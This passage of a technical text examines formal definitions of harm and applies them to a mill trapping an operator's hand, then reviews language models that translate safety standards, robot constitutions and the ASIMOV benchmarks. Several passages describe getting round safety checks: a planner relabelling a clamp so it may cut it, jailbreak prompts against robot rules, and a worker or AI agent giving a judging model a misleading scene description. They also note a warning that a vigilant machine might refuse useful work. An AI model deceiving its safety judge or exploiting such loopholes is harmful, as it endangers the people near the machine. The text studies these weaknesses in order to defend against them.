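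Weld and Etzioni (1994) developed the first kind of definition in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to a law in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They asked how to formalise "harm", how software could avoid it without too much computation, what should happen when an order conflicts with the First Law, and when a machine should stop people from harming themselves.

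They considered scoring every state of the world, but the software might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Instead, they wrote down a few conditions and had the software accept any plan that met them.

### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

The software is a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions that achieves a goal. People can give it two kinds of condition. The stricter one, dont-disturb(C), forbids any action that makes the statement C false. If W₀ is the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ is the state after action j, then for every j:

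if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

The weaker one, restore(C), lets C become false for a while, as long as it is true again after the last action, n. It also gives way if the goal G requires C to be false:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wₙ, or G implies that C is false

A dont-disturb condition therefore overrides an order, and an order overrides a restore condition.

In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, a program must free disk space without destroying files that nobody has backed up, so every file must either be on tape or still exist. A milling machine could have a similar condition, that every object must be either stock or intact. Milling the block satisfies this condition because the block is stock, but milling the clamp violates it.

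Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each condition. If they conflict, it has four options:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already there at the start, the action causes no new violation, so the planner can add it.

2. Confront: if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner first rules those out. Moving the table crushes a hand only if a hand is in the gap, so the planner could first have the operator close the door.

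3. Evade: if the condition offers an alternative, the planner makes the alternative true. For example, it copies a file to tape before deleting it.

4. Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal. If there is none, it rejects the order.

Evasion could become a loophole on a mill. If the planner could change an object's label, it could relabel the clamp as stock and then cut it.

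For restore conditions, the planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal and then adds steps to clean up. If it can't find a way to clean up one thing, it moves on to the next.

The checks for dont-disturb are fast, because the time to check each new action grows only with the number of its effects and the length of the conditions. The assumptions are a bigger obstacle, because none of them holds when an operator's hand is near the machine. The planner must have complete and correct information about the starting state, only the planner's own actions may change the world, and every action must have a predictable result.

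Both conditions also protect only what was true at the start. If a hand is already trapped when planning begins, the statement "no hand is trapped" is false in W₀, so neither condition requires the planner to free the hand.

### Why irreversibility is the wrong test for cutting metal

Cleaning up works well in kitchens and on computers because most actions there can be undone. For example, a program can compress a file again after reading it. But a mill could not work under a general rule that a machine may do only what it can undo.

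The aluminium blank from the Cluj-Napoca experiment weighed about 316 grams. If the finished part weighs 120 grams, the mill has irreversibly turned almost 200 grams of metal into chips. A gouge that removes 1 gram from the clamp is also irreversible, but far smaller. A bruised finger heals within weeks. If harm were ranked by the amount of permanent change, the ordinary cut would be the worst of the three, followed by the gouge and then the bruise.

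The exception for goals helps a little. An order for a finished bracket implies that the block won't stay whole, so the planner doesn't have to satisfy restore(block is whole). But the order doesn't imply a worn cutter or used coolant, and the planner can't restore those either. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that achieving a goal can require some damage, and ask how much. They suggest also requiring the machine to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but checking this may again require comparing every plan.

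Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards, later replaced such lists with general penalties for side effects. Some penalties grow when an action makes other states of the world harder to reach than if the machine had done nothing. Others grow when an action changes the machine's ability to pursue other goals. With these penalties, a designer doesn't have to foresee every object worth protecting. But the designer would still have to exempt the material the machine is meant to cut, because each pass of the cutter changes it irreversibly.

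### Worse off than under a baseline

Cutting metal is no problem for the other kind of definition, because it considers only how people fare. Philosophers call it the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They replaced "without it" with a baseline, an alternative action that the user of the formula has to choose:

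h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yₐ̄ = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action, x the circumstances and y the result. The baseline action is ā, and y* is a possible result of that action. U measures the person's well-being. For each y*, the formula takes the well-being the person lost compared with the baseline, or zero if they lost none, and multiplies it by the probability that the baseline would have led to y*. The harm is the sum of these products over every y*.

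Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. With either treatment 80 percent survive, but half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. With no treatment as the baseline, treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients and treatment 1 harms nobody.

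Software that maximises only average well-being rates the two treatments equally. To make it choose treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, so that the software maximises U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm.

Their main theorem concerns software that instead uses an ordinary score, which depends only on the action, the circumstances and the result. They prove that for any such score, the environment can change in a way that makes the software needlessly harmful, even if it trains again after the change. Software is needlessly harmful when it chooses one action although another would have given at least as much average well-being with less harm. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the baseline, and well-being must depend partly on results, not only on the choice of action.

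The proof constructs two environments in which each action leads to good and bad results at the same rates in both. The environments differ only in which people would have done better under the baseline, so one action is more harmful than another in the first environment and less harmful in the second. A score based on results ranks the two actions the same way in both environments, so it must be wrong in one.

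The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. A factory's accident log contains only results, and because the two environments have identical statistics, software that learns only from such a log can't distinguish them, whatever formula it uses. To apply the harm formula, the software also needs a causal model, which describes how each action produces its result and therefore what another action would have done in the same case.

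When no causal model is available, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper limit on the probability of harm. Harm can't be more common than bad results under the action or good results under the baseline, so the limit is the smaller of those two rates. In the example, 20 percent of patients die under either treatment and 50 percent survive untreated, so the limit is 20 percent for both treatments. This limit can't underestimate the harm, but it doesn't distinguish the treatment that harms nobody from the one that harms 10 percent.

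### The drug-dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the penalty on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related illnesses. They used an existing model, based on several randomised trials, to predict how much a given dose reduces symptoms. They counted a patient as harmed if the patient's symptoms ended up worse than they would have been without the drug.

The dose that improved symptoms most on average was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. Giving up 0.2 percent of the maximum improvement halved the harm, and giving up 2 percent reduced it by 90 percent.

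These percentages look more impressive than the absolute amounts. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 milligrams is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. The model also leaves out side effects, which are probably a more important reason to lower a dose. The experiment does show that the calculation is practical with a good causal model. Here the model came from randomised trials, and nobody could run such trials on hands trapped in machines.

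### A cause and a default level of well-being

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a different test. The action must have caused the outcome in a precise sense, and the outcome must be below a default level of well-being, d.

Let x be the action, x′ an alternative, o the outcome and u(o) the person's well-being. Choosing x rather than x′ causes o rather than another outcome o′ if three conditions hold:

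- AC1: x and o both happened.
- AC2: if x′ had happened instead, while certain other facts W stayed as they really were, the outcome would have been o′.
- AC3: x contains nothing superfluous. If it is a group of actions, no smaller group would meet the other conditions.

The action x harms the person if two further conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d
- H2: x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

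AC2 covers cases in which a second threat would have caused the injury if the first had not. Suppose the mill's table crushes an operator's hand, and the loading robot would have crushed it a tenth of a second later. The hand would have been crushed even if the table had not moved, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise shows no harm. Under AC2, we may hold fixed that the robot never touched the hand. The hand would then have been fine if the table had stayed still, so the table caused the injury.

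Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an extended version of their formula, which ignores how the table's move affects the robot. Beckers and colleagues object that the user can choose which effects to ignore and so adjust the result.

Holding facts fixed can also make an action count as harmful when it prevented something worse. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the other car would have injured him more severely. But if we hold fixed that the two cars didn't collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve counts as harming him.

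The definition therefore has an optional condition for "strict" harm:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to, with nothing held fixed

Whether the swerve harmed Bob depends on which options the model includes. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the swerve fails H3, because doing nothing would have led to a worse crash. But Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes alerting the driver as a third option, and Bob is right, the swerve strictly harmed him.

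Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as:

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

They use whichever alternative gives the largest value. They also allow a range of outcomes that are neither harm nor benefit. If an uninjured hand scores 100 and the range starts at 98, a scratch that scores 99 isn't harm, although it would be under ISO 12100.

### One trapped hand, three baselines

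A mill's table has trapped an operator's hand against the clamp and is still pushing gently. The controller can continue the program, stop the axis and hold it in place, or reverse it. The invented scores below run from 0 (loss of the hand) to 100 (no injury).

| Action | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The hand is crushed | 10 |
| Stop | The hand stays trapped until a colleague comes | 60 |
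| Reverse | The hand is free but bruised | 90 |

Richens and colleagues calculate harm as the baseline's score minus the action's score, or zero if the result is negative. "Machine off" means somebody switched the mill off before the operator reached in.

| Action | Machine off (100) | Normal program (10) | Best available action (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Stop | 40 | 0 | 30 |
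| Reverse | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline is the machine being off, even reversing counts as harmful, because the existing trap is treated as an effect of the decision. If the baseline is the normal program, nothing counts as harmful, not even crushing the hand, because the program would have crushed it anyway. If the baseline is the best available action, reversing counts as harmless but stopping counts as harmful. Many safety functions nevertheless stop the machine, which can leave a person trapped.

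The wording of the baseline also matters. If "machine off" meant cutting the power at this moment, the hand would stay trapped and the baseline would score about 60, so stopping would count as harmless.

Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the verdict depends on the default level d:

| Action | d = 100 (no injury) | d = 60 (trapped but not crushed) | d = 10 (crushed) |
|---|---|---|---|
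| Continue | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Stop | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing is never harmful here, because no alternative would have been better. If the control had no reversing function, stopping wouldn't be harmful either, whatever the value of d. Adding the function therefore makes a manufacturer's existing stop harmful by this definition, which creates an awkward incentive to leave the function out.

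Reversing has the lowest harm, or ties for it, in all of these tables, so a controller that also considers well-being would reverse. That can change when the controller is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the operator's other hand is behind the table and reversing would crush it, giving a score of 10. Reversing then scores 82 on average, and stopping still scores 60.

An engineer might choose stopping as the baseline if it is the machine's usual safe response. Reversing makes the operator 50 points worse off than stopping in one case out of ten, so its expected harm is 5. Stopping has an expected harm of 0 because it is the baseline. With the penalty, reversing is worth 82 − 5λ and stopping is worth 60, so the controller stops and leaves the hand trapped if λ is greater than 4.4. In the drug experiment, λ was as high as 100. Under the other three baselines, the controller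 reverses whatever the value of λ.

Statisticians disagree about the same choice in medicine, as Beckers and colleagues describe. Dawid and Senn, like Sarvet and Stensrud, defend the usual rule of treating a patient if treatment improves the chances on average. Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to the chance that treatment kills someone who would have recovered without it. The controller should reverse under the usual rule, but stop if harm is given enough extra weight.

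### Two machines at once, and a robot that doesn't help

Suppose the table and the robot reach the operator's hand at the same instant, each with enough force to crush it. If either had stayed still, the other would have crushed the hand anyway. The formula of Richens and colleagues therefore gives zero harm for each machine, even though the hand is crushed. Ignoring the effect of one machine on the other doesn't help, because neither affected the other.

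Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, only the two moves together are a cause, so they harm the operator jointly, and each is part of that cause. A rule for a single machine would have to forbid it from being part of a harmful cause, which is broader than forbidding harm.

If one controller commands both machines, it can treat the two moves as a single action and compare them with both machines at rest, which gives a harm of 90 points. If the mill and the robot have separate controllers from different companies, each controller could correctly calculate that it had harmed nobody.

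Failing to help raises a different problem, because the amount of harm depends on which action is the baseline. Suppose a heavy workpiece slips from a hoist that a colleague is operating by hand, and it pins an operator's arm. The loading robot could lift it off but keeps loading parts. The operator's well-being is 40 with the arm pinned and would be 80 if the robot helped. The robot's harm is zero if the baseline is "keep loading" and 40 if the baseline is "lift the workpiece".

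In the account of Beckers and colleagues, the robot's choice to keep loading caused the arm to stay pinned, so whether the robot harmed the operator depends on d. If d is 40, neither the robot nor the colleague who let the workpiece slip harmed the operator, which is absurd in the colleague's case. If d is 100, both did.

Richens and colleagues raise this objection with a story about golf clubs. Alice keeps her clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he'd had a club. Any default high enough to make Eve's robbery harmful also makes Alice's decision harmful, although most people would say she only failed to benefit Bob. The objection is fair for Alice, but the designers of a robot with a duty to protect people may want such a failure to count as harm, as Asimov's First Law would require.

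Weld and Etzioni call a machine "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves. They expect users to find this extremely annoying. They also warn that the machine might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

### Replies from both sides

Beckers and colleagues argue that a do-nothing baseline gives a strange result in the example with the two treatments. A doctor who treats nobody would harm nobody, so giving no treatment would be less harmful than treatment 2. They instead take a cured patient as the default and compare all the options at once. By their count, treatment 1 harms the 16 percent of patients who die but would have survived with treatment 2, and treatment 2 harms 20 percent.

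Richens and colleagues reply that a harm score of zero for the baseline action has no moral meaning, since any action is harmless compared with itself. In their view, anyone judging a doctor's failure to treat should use the standard treatment as the baseline. They add that medicine usually measures harm against no treatment, so a drug that works less well than another is normally called less effective, not harmful.

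They give their own counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Under AC2 we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

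Richens and colleagues offer no general method for selecting a baseline, and Beckers and colleagues offer none for selecting a default, so both leave the decisive choice to the user. That is reasonable for a formal definition but risky for a machine, because the company that chooses the baseline may benefit from a lenient one. The most dangerous choice is to use the machine's normal program as the comparison, because then nothing the program does counts as harm.

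*Quantifying Harm* also considers very small risks. It assumes that a driverless car at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and that driving 20 percent slower halves it. Expected harm is lower for the slower car, but most people want the faster one. The formula can match their preference if it treats such small probabilities as zero. Beckers and colleagues present this as a description of how people judge, and leave policymakers to decide how far to follow it. Treating such small probabilities as zero would be a mistake on a mill, because the risk is repeated so often. Designers can assume 57,600 door openings a year for a hand-loaded machine, and at that rate a one-in-a-million risk of death per opening adds up to an annual chance of almost 6 percent.

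### Later work

Most of these examples involve a single choice, while milling programs are long sequences of actions. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) proposes a definition of cause for such sequences, using a logic that describes how each action changes the world. The paper names harm as one reason to study causes and robot programming as a possible application. Such a definition might help identify which line of a program caused an injury.

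An outsider may not be able to check whether a controller estimates harm correctly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observing an AI system's behaviour is not enough to infer the system's estimate of how harmful its decisions are. They assume the system acts on an internal model of the world. Different models can fit everything an observer has seen and still imply different amounts of harm.

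They give a related example of a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Two internal models both match all the data but recommend opposite treatments for patients who also take a blood pressure drug. A controller that stopped correctly in every test with a dummy hand could likewise have the wrong model of what reversing would do, and testers would need access to the model itself to find the error.

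### The data a controller would need

To apply either account to the trapped hand, a controller would need far more data than an ordinary mill provides.

| What the controller needs | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a hand is trapped, and where | Cameras or force sensors | The table or coolant may hide the hand |
| What is behind the table | More cameras | Another hand can arrive after the last image |
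| The result of each action, including those not taken | A simulation of the machine and the hand | Nobody can test it on real trapped hands |
| A score for each injury | Medical records or estimates of injury costs | People disagree about how much worse one injury is than another |
| The baseline or default level | The manufacturer, a regulator or the law | There is no agreed choice |
| The order of events across machines | Logs with synchronised clocks | The mill and the robot may keep separate logs |

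The last row matters mainly for Beckers and colleagues' definition, because its result can depend on whether the table or the robot touched the hand first.

The third row is the hardest. Richens and colleagues note that a simulation can measure "what would have happened" directly, because it can replay the same moment with the same random factors and a different action. A digital twin could simulate the trapped hand three times, once for each option. The accuracy of the answer would depend on the twin's model of the hand, and even the stiffness values that ISO uses for body parts are uncertain.

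Computing time is a smaller problem. The example has three actions and two possibilities for what is behind the table, so it has only six results to compare. Beckers and colleagues show that their test can take exponentially longer as variables are added, because there are more combinations of facts to hold fixed. Twenty such facts give about a million combinations. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this and point out that even their own drug model has a continuous range of doses and effects, which the test can't handle.

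An accident investigator could apply either definition more easily than a controller could, because the investigator has weeks, witnesses and a medical report on the injury, while the controller has a fraction of a second. The controller's designers would probably do the calculation in advance for each way a hand can be trapped, and store only the result as a predicate with an action attached, such as "if the force on the table rises while the door is open and the space behind the table is clear, reverse by 10 millimetres".

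## Safety rules in words, applied by a language model

A designer who decides in advance how a controller should respond to a trapped hand usually starts from rules others wrote in ordinary language. A language model can help apply these rules in two ways. It can translate a rule into a fixed predicate before the machine runs, which conventional software then applies. Or it can reread the rule in each new situation and judge whether the next action would break it.

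A translated rule is fast and always gives the same answer, but it covers only what the translation included. A model that evaluates each situation can respond to hazards nobody listed, though it is slower and may answer the same question differently each time.

### A standard turned into a distance

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, describe a translation system for robots that work beside people. It works as follows:

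1. A prompt tells a language model to act as a senior functional safety expert and interpret ISO 13849-1, the standard on the reliability of safety functions, for a particular workplace.

2. Software extracts four items from the answer: the highest speed at which the robot and a person approach each other (v), the time the system needs to produce a stop signal (T), the robot's braking distance (b), and how reliably the hardware must detect its own faults.

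3. The software adds a margin and builds the predicate d ≥ vT + 1.5b, where d is the current distance between the robot and the person.

4. The software checks the answer against Category 3, a class of design in which a single fault must not disable the safety function. If the answer doesn't fit, the process stops with an error.

After that, the language model has no further role. Conventional software evaluates the predicate while the robot moves.

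ISO 13849-1 can't supply most of these values. The braking distance depends on the robot, and Huang and colleagues had to measure the signal time themselves. A language model asked for a braking distance might give a plausible number from its training data.

The formula has a bigger problem. Take the loading robot from the earlier example, which moves at 1 metre a second and brakes within 0.3 seconds and 150 millimetres, while the operator walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. The slowest signal that Huang and colleagues measured took 57.66 milliseconds. The predicate then requires:

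2.6 m/s × 0.05766 s + 1.5 × 150 mm = 375 mm

But the operator walks another 480 millimetres while the robot brakes. The two need about 780 millimetres between them, before any allowance for sensor error or an outstretched arm. If the robot started to react at 375 millimetres, it would still be moving at about 0.7 metres a second when they collided.

If the robot brakes at a constant rate, the extra half of the braking distance is enough only if the person walks at no more than a quarter of the robot's initial speed. Huang and colleagues give the factor of 1.5 as an example, so an engineer could choose a larger one, but this robot would need a factor of about 4.2. The separation formula for robots avoids this problem because it includes the distance the person walks before the robot stops.

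### Who checks the translation

Huang and colleagues describe the translated predicates as "subject to engineering verification" but don't explain how to verify them. The check in step 4 concerns hardware faults, so it would not reveal that the formula leaves out part of the operator's walk. They also don't name the language model or report how often its translations were correct.

One reason to use a language model is that people who interpret a standard by hand take a long time and may reach different conclusions, which leads to inconsistent safety settings. Writing down each step from the standard to the predicate would also make it easier to trace where a number came from.

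But a small mistake in translation can have large effects. On a milling machine with its door open, a rotary axis must stay below 50 revolutions a minute and its rim below 15 metres a minute. If a model wrote "or" in place of "and", the predicate would still look tidy and run without errors, but the controller would allow a table half a metre across to turn at 50 revolutions a minute. Its rim would move at about 79 metres a minute, more than five times the limit.

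An engineer could find such mistakes by testing the predicate on cases with known answers. Someone who knows the standard, preferably not the person who wrote the prompt, could list permitted and forbidden situations for each limit. A case in which the operator walks towards a braking robot would have shown that 375 millimetres is too little.

### Two boards that watch the same robot

The working system has two identical computer boards, each built around a Rockchip RK3588, an inexpensive chip that can run neural networks. Each board detects people in camera images and produces its own stop signal. The boards also exchange regular messages, called heartbeats, and measure each other's voltages.

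The robot stops if a person is in the stop zone, moves at reduced speed if they are in a warning zone further out, and at full speed if they are beyond that.

Huang and colleagues timed the boards over 10,000 cycles in three scenes: one worker in plain view, one partly hidden, and two or more workers together. A signal took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average. At that rate, 10,000 cycles last only about six minutes, so a full shift would probably include some cycles slower than 57.66 milliseconds. The software triggers an emergency stop whenever a cycle exceeds a time limit.

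These tests measured speed. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the boards failed to detect a worker, which matters most when the worker is partly hidden. Two identical boards would probably miss the same person.

The researchers also caused faults deliberately:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
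| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The system waits two seconds before it reports a sensor fault so that brief disturbances don't stop the robot. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so the operator depends on the other board having a working camera. Huang and colleagues call the system a practical path towards performance level d, but don't claim that it is certified.

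### Telling an operator from an intruder

Huang and colleagues criticise distance rules because ordinary sensors can't distinguish a certified operator from an intruder, or a normal movement from a dangerous one. They argue this causes needless stops and missed dangers. They want a definition of safety that also covers unfamiliar objects and unusual behaviour, such as a sudden fall.

A robot arm injures a trained hand as badly as an untrained one, but training affects whether a person notices the danger and pulls back in time. That could justify stopping the robot earlier for a stranger. If the camera mistook the stranger for an operator, the robot would still keep the ordinary distance. Letting it come closer than that to a recognised operator would be much riskier, since a certified operator can also be tired or looking the other way.

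The predicate that Huang and colleagues run on the robot is still a distance rule. Separately, on a workstation, they tested how well the software recognises unusual objects and behaviour. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the software scores a random abnormal example higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.84, 0.75 and 0.45 on three datasets of industrial processes, and 0.74, 0.64 and 0.87 on three of human behaviour.

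None of the six datasets seems to test whether software can tell a trained worker from an untrained one. A badge reader, or the key that selects the mill's operating mode, would probably distinguish them better than a camera.

### A catalogue of harms built from verbs

A translated rule can't cover a hazard that neither the standard nor the prompt mentions. In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) propose using verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison" to find missing features. They call these thick harm verbs because each conveys both how something happens and that it is bad. "Injure" is less useful because it conveys the result but not the mechanism.

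Human analysts, helped by a language model, break each verb down into the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a machine would have to track. For a hand on a mill's table, "crush" could break down like this:

| Part of the meaning | On the mill | Where the data could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A hand, the moving table, the fixed clamp | A camera for the hand, axis positions and a 3D model for the rest |
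| Properties | The hand is soft and about 30 mm thick, and the other two are hard | Values set in advance |
| Mechanism | The gap closes until it is narrower than the hand | Axis position and direction |
| Conditions | The hand stays in the gap, and the table can't stop in time | A camera, and the known stopping distance |

The predicate is then "a hand is in the gap, the gap is closing, and its width is no more than the hand's thickness plus the stopping distance". At 5 metres a minute, with the response time and braking assumed earlier, the table needs 6 millimetres to stop, so the controller has to start braking by the time the gap narrows to 36 millimetres.

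The controller already has almost all the facts this predicate needs, or an engineer can enter them once. The only missing fact is whether a hand is in the gap. The method is attractive because an engineer can see from the predicate which sensor to add.

A single verb covers few cases, though. Once the table has stopped against the hand, "crush" may no longer apply and the catalogue needs "trap". "Cut" describes the mill's normal work as well as an injury, so its meaning depends entirely on what is being cut. English has "deafen" for hearing loss, but no everyday verb for what coolant mist did to the machine operator with inflamed lungs. "Poison" comes closest, but his illness was an immune reaction.

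Analysts also have nothing to check a finished catalogue against. Khan and Prithula (2026) complain in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* that no field that uses the word "harm" has a systematic or agreed list of harms.

### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind's robotics researchers wrote the rules in English and used a language model to apply them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The software places the constitution at the start of the prompt, followed by an image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction. The model then answers whether the instruction violates the constitution.

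In one example, somebody tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini model judged this a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

People could write the rules themselves, but Sermanet and colleagues wanted to cover rare situations that nobody would think of. They generated rules from ordinary scenes:

1. They took a random frame from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras had recorded in homes and offices.

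2. Gemini proposed a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.

3. Gemini invented several situations for the new image, each with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions.

4. It also wrote a rule against the undesirable ones, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

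5. Software went through the rules and kept each one only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

The researchers then had a language model revise the rules. For each rule, the model invents a case in which obeying it would be wrong, amends the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more cases. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the robot would have to cut the patient. The amendment lets the robot minimise harm instead. After ten rounds, rules tend to become general and wordy.

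Sermanet and colleagues argue that a written constitution is useful even if a model already has the knowledge to generate one, because smaller, faster models may lack that knowledge and because people can read and edit a text. In some tests, they also told models to treat good as bad and bad as good, and found that a long, detailed constitution withstood this instruction better than a short one.

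Some of the generated rules would work badly in a factory. One is "I should avoid putting my fingers in small gaps or spaces", but a loading robot has to reach into the clamp. Another requires the robot to move "slowly and predictably" near people but doesn't specify a speed. Sermanet and colleagues expect each workplace to adapt its constitution. They suggest that a factory might add a rule to freeze when people are around, which a hospital could not use.

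### The ASIMOV questions and scores

The researchers also used the edited images in ASIMOV, a set of test questions, and added others based on hospital records. The US injury surveillance system NEISS collects short reports from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Gemini turned reports from 2023 into scenes described by the injured person. In one, a man slicing carrots on a mandoline has to decide whether to use the guard.

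People voted on whether instructions were desirable, and the main score is how often a model agrees with them. Harm in this test therefore means roughly anything the voters didn't want the robot to do, which is broader than injury. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective and can differ between people.

The best combination of model and constitution agreed with people 84.3 percent of the time, more than the models did with human-written rules or no rules. Revision raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. Even the best combination gave the wrong verdict on about one question in six. The questions are meant to be difficult, so a robot would presumably do better in ordinary work. But a model that judged 57,600 door openings a year and was right 99.9 percent of the time would still misjudge about 58 of them.

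A new version appeared in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 generations of models on 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a rule about the robot's own limits.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury from a text | 92.3% correct, average of the three best models |
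| Judge whether that injury would be severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct, best model |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct, best model |
| Find the last moment to intervene in a video | Off by 0.75 seconds on average, best model |
| Point only at objects within the robot's limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

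The models were best at naming a danger and worse at predicting how an action would affect it, although a controller needs the prediction more. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised risks less often in video than in text by 27 percentage points, and GPT-5 by 40. Gemini's gap was smaller, but Google's own software generated the videos, which may have helped Gemini.

The researchers had five people label each scenario and video, and removed those on which the five disagreed too much. That makes the scores more reliable but leaves out unclear cases, which are common on a shop floor. Because the injuries come from emergency departments, the test is also unlikely to include hearing loss from 20 years of noise.

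Google DeepMind released two more tests in 2026. One of them, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

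ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released on 10 November, tests resistance to prompts meant to make a robot ignore its safety rules. Google reported 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

### Conflicting rules and convenient descriptions

Suppose a robot with one of the generated constitutions has trapped an operator's hand. The constitution has 18 rules. One requires the robot to activate emergency systems without hesitation if a situation becomes unsafe, another to ask a supervisor about unfamiliar situations, and a third to "obtain consent before performing any actions". But an emergency stop may keep the hand trapped, a supervisor may take minutes to arrive, and the operator may have fainted and be unable to consent. The constitution puts human safety first, but that doesn't settle which rule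 to follow, because all three are supposed to serve safety.

Ranking the rules doesn't always help either. Asimov's laws are strictly ranked, yet in his story *Runaround* a robot runs in circles because it must obey a command to go somewhere but also avoid the danger there. Sermanet and colleagues' revision process looks for conflicts like these. But the amendment it produced for the surgery case, "minimise harm", again requires choosing a baseline and a score for each injury.

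The verdict also depends on the description of the situation. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg is fine for a robot that demolishes wooden structures but wrong for one that clears a dining table. Sermanet and colleagues make their questions harder by having a language model add a sentence to a scene that reverses the correct answer, such as a detail about a lawnmower's grip on a steep slope.

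A worker in a hurry could do the same. If they type that the door is open for maintenance and nobody is near the mill, the model may approve a fast movement that would be safe in the situation described, even though a colleague is actually leaning into the machine. An AI agent that writes programs could send the judging model a similarly misleading description. An interlock doesn't have this weakness, because it gets its information from the door switch. A factory that uses a model as a judge should therefore give it the switch and sensor readings directly.

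Sermanet and colleagues propose a similar system, which they had not built. A separate "safety brain" would check every instruction before it reaches the robot's body, and would receive camera images that nobody can tamper with.

### Facts that the camera can't see

For many early ASIMOV questions, a model could judge the instruction without looking at the image. The researchers therefore collected pairs such as "place paper under this" and "place finger under this", for which the answer depends on the object in the picture. In a related test, *GuardianBench* (2026) keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction, to see whether a model detects when an ordinary request becomes dangerous in that scene.

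On a mill, the image alone may not be enough. A photograph of a finger under the spindle head looks the same whether the brake is new or worn, and whether or not the drives have power. The controller has some of this information, and a brake test can provide more.

Weight is another example. One ASIMOV robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and can't lift more. An aluminium cube 15 centimetres wide weighs about 9 kilograms, so one arm is enough. A steel cube of the same size weighs about 26 kilograms, which is too heavy even for both arms. The two cubes may look identical under a film of oil or grey paint.

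A camera can also miss a person. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when somebody is nearby and resumes work on its own once the area is clear. Restarting automatically is convenient in a store room, but inside a large machine the area can look clear because a person is kneeling behind the table.

### One second on a moving axis

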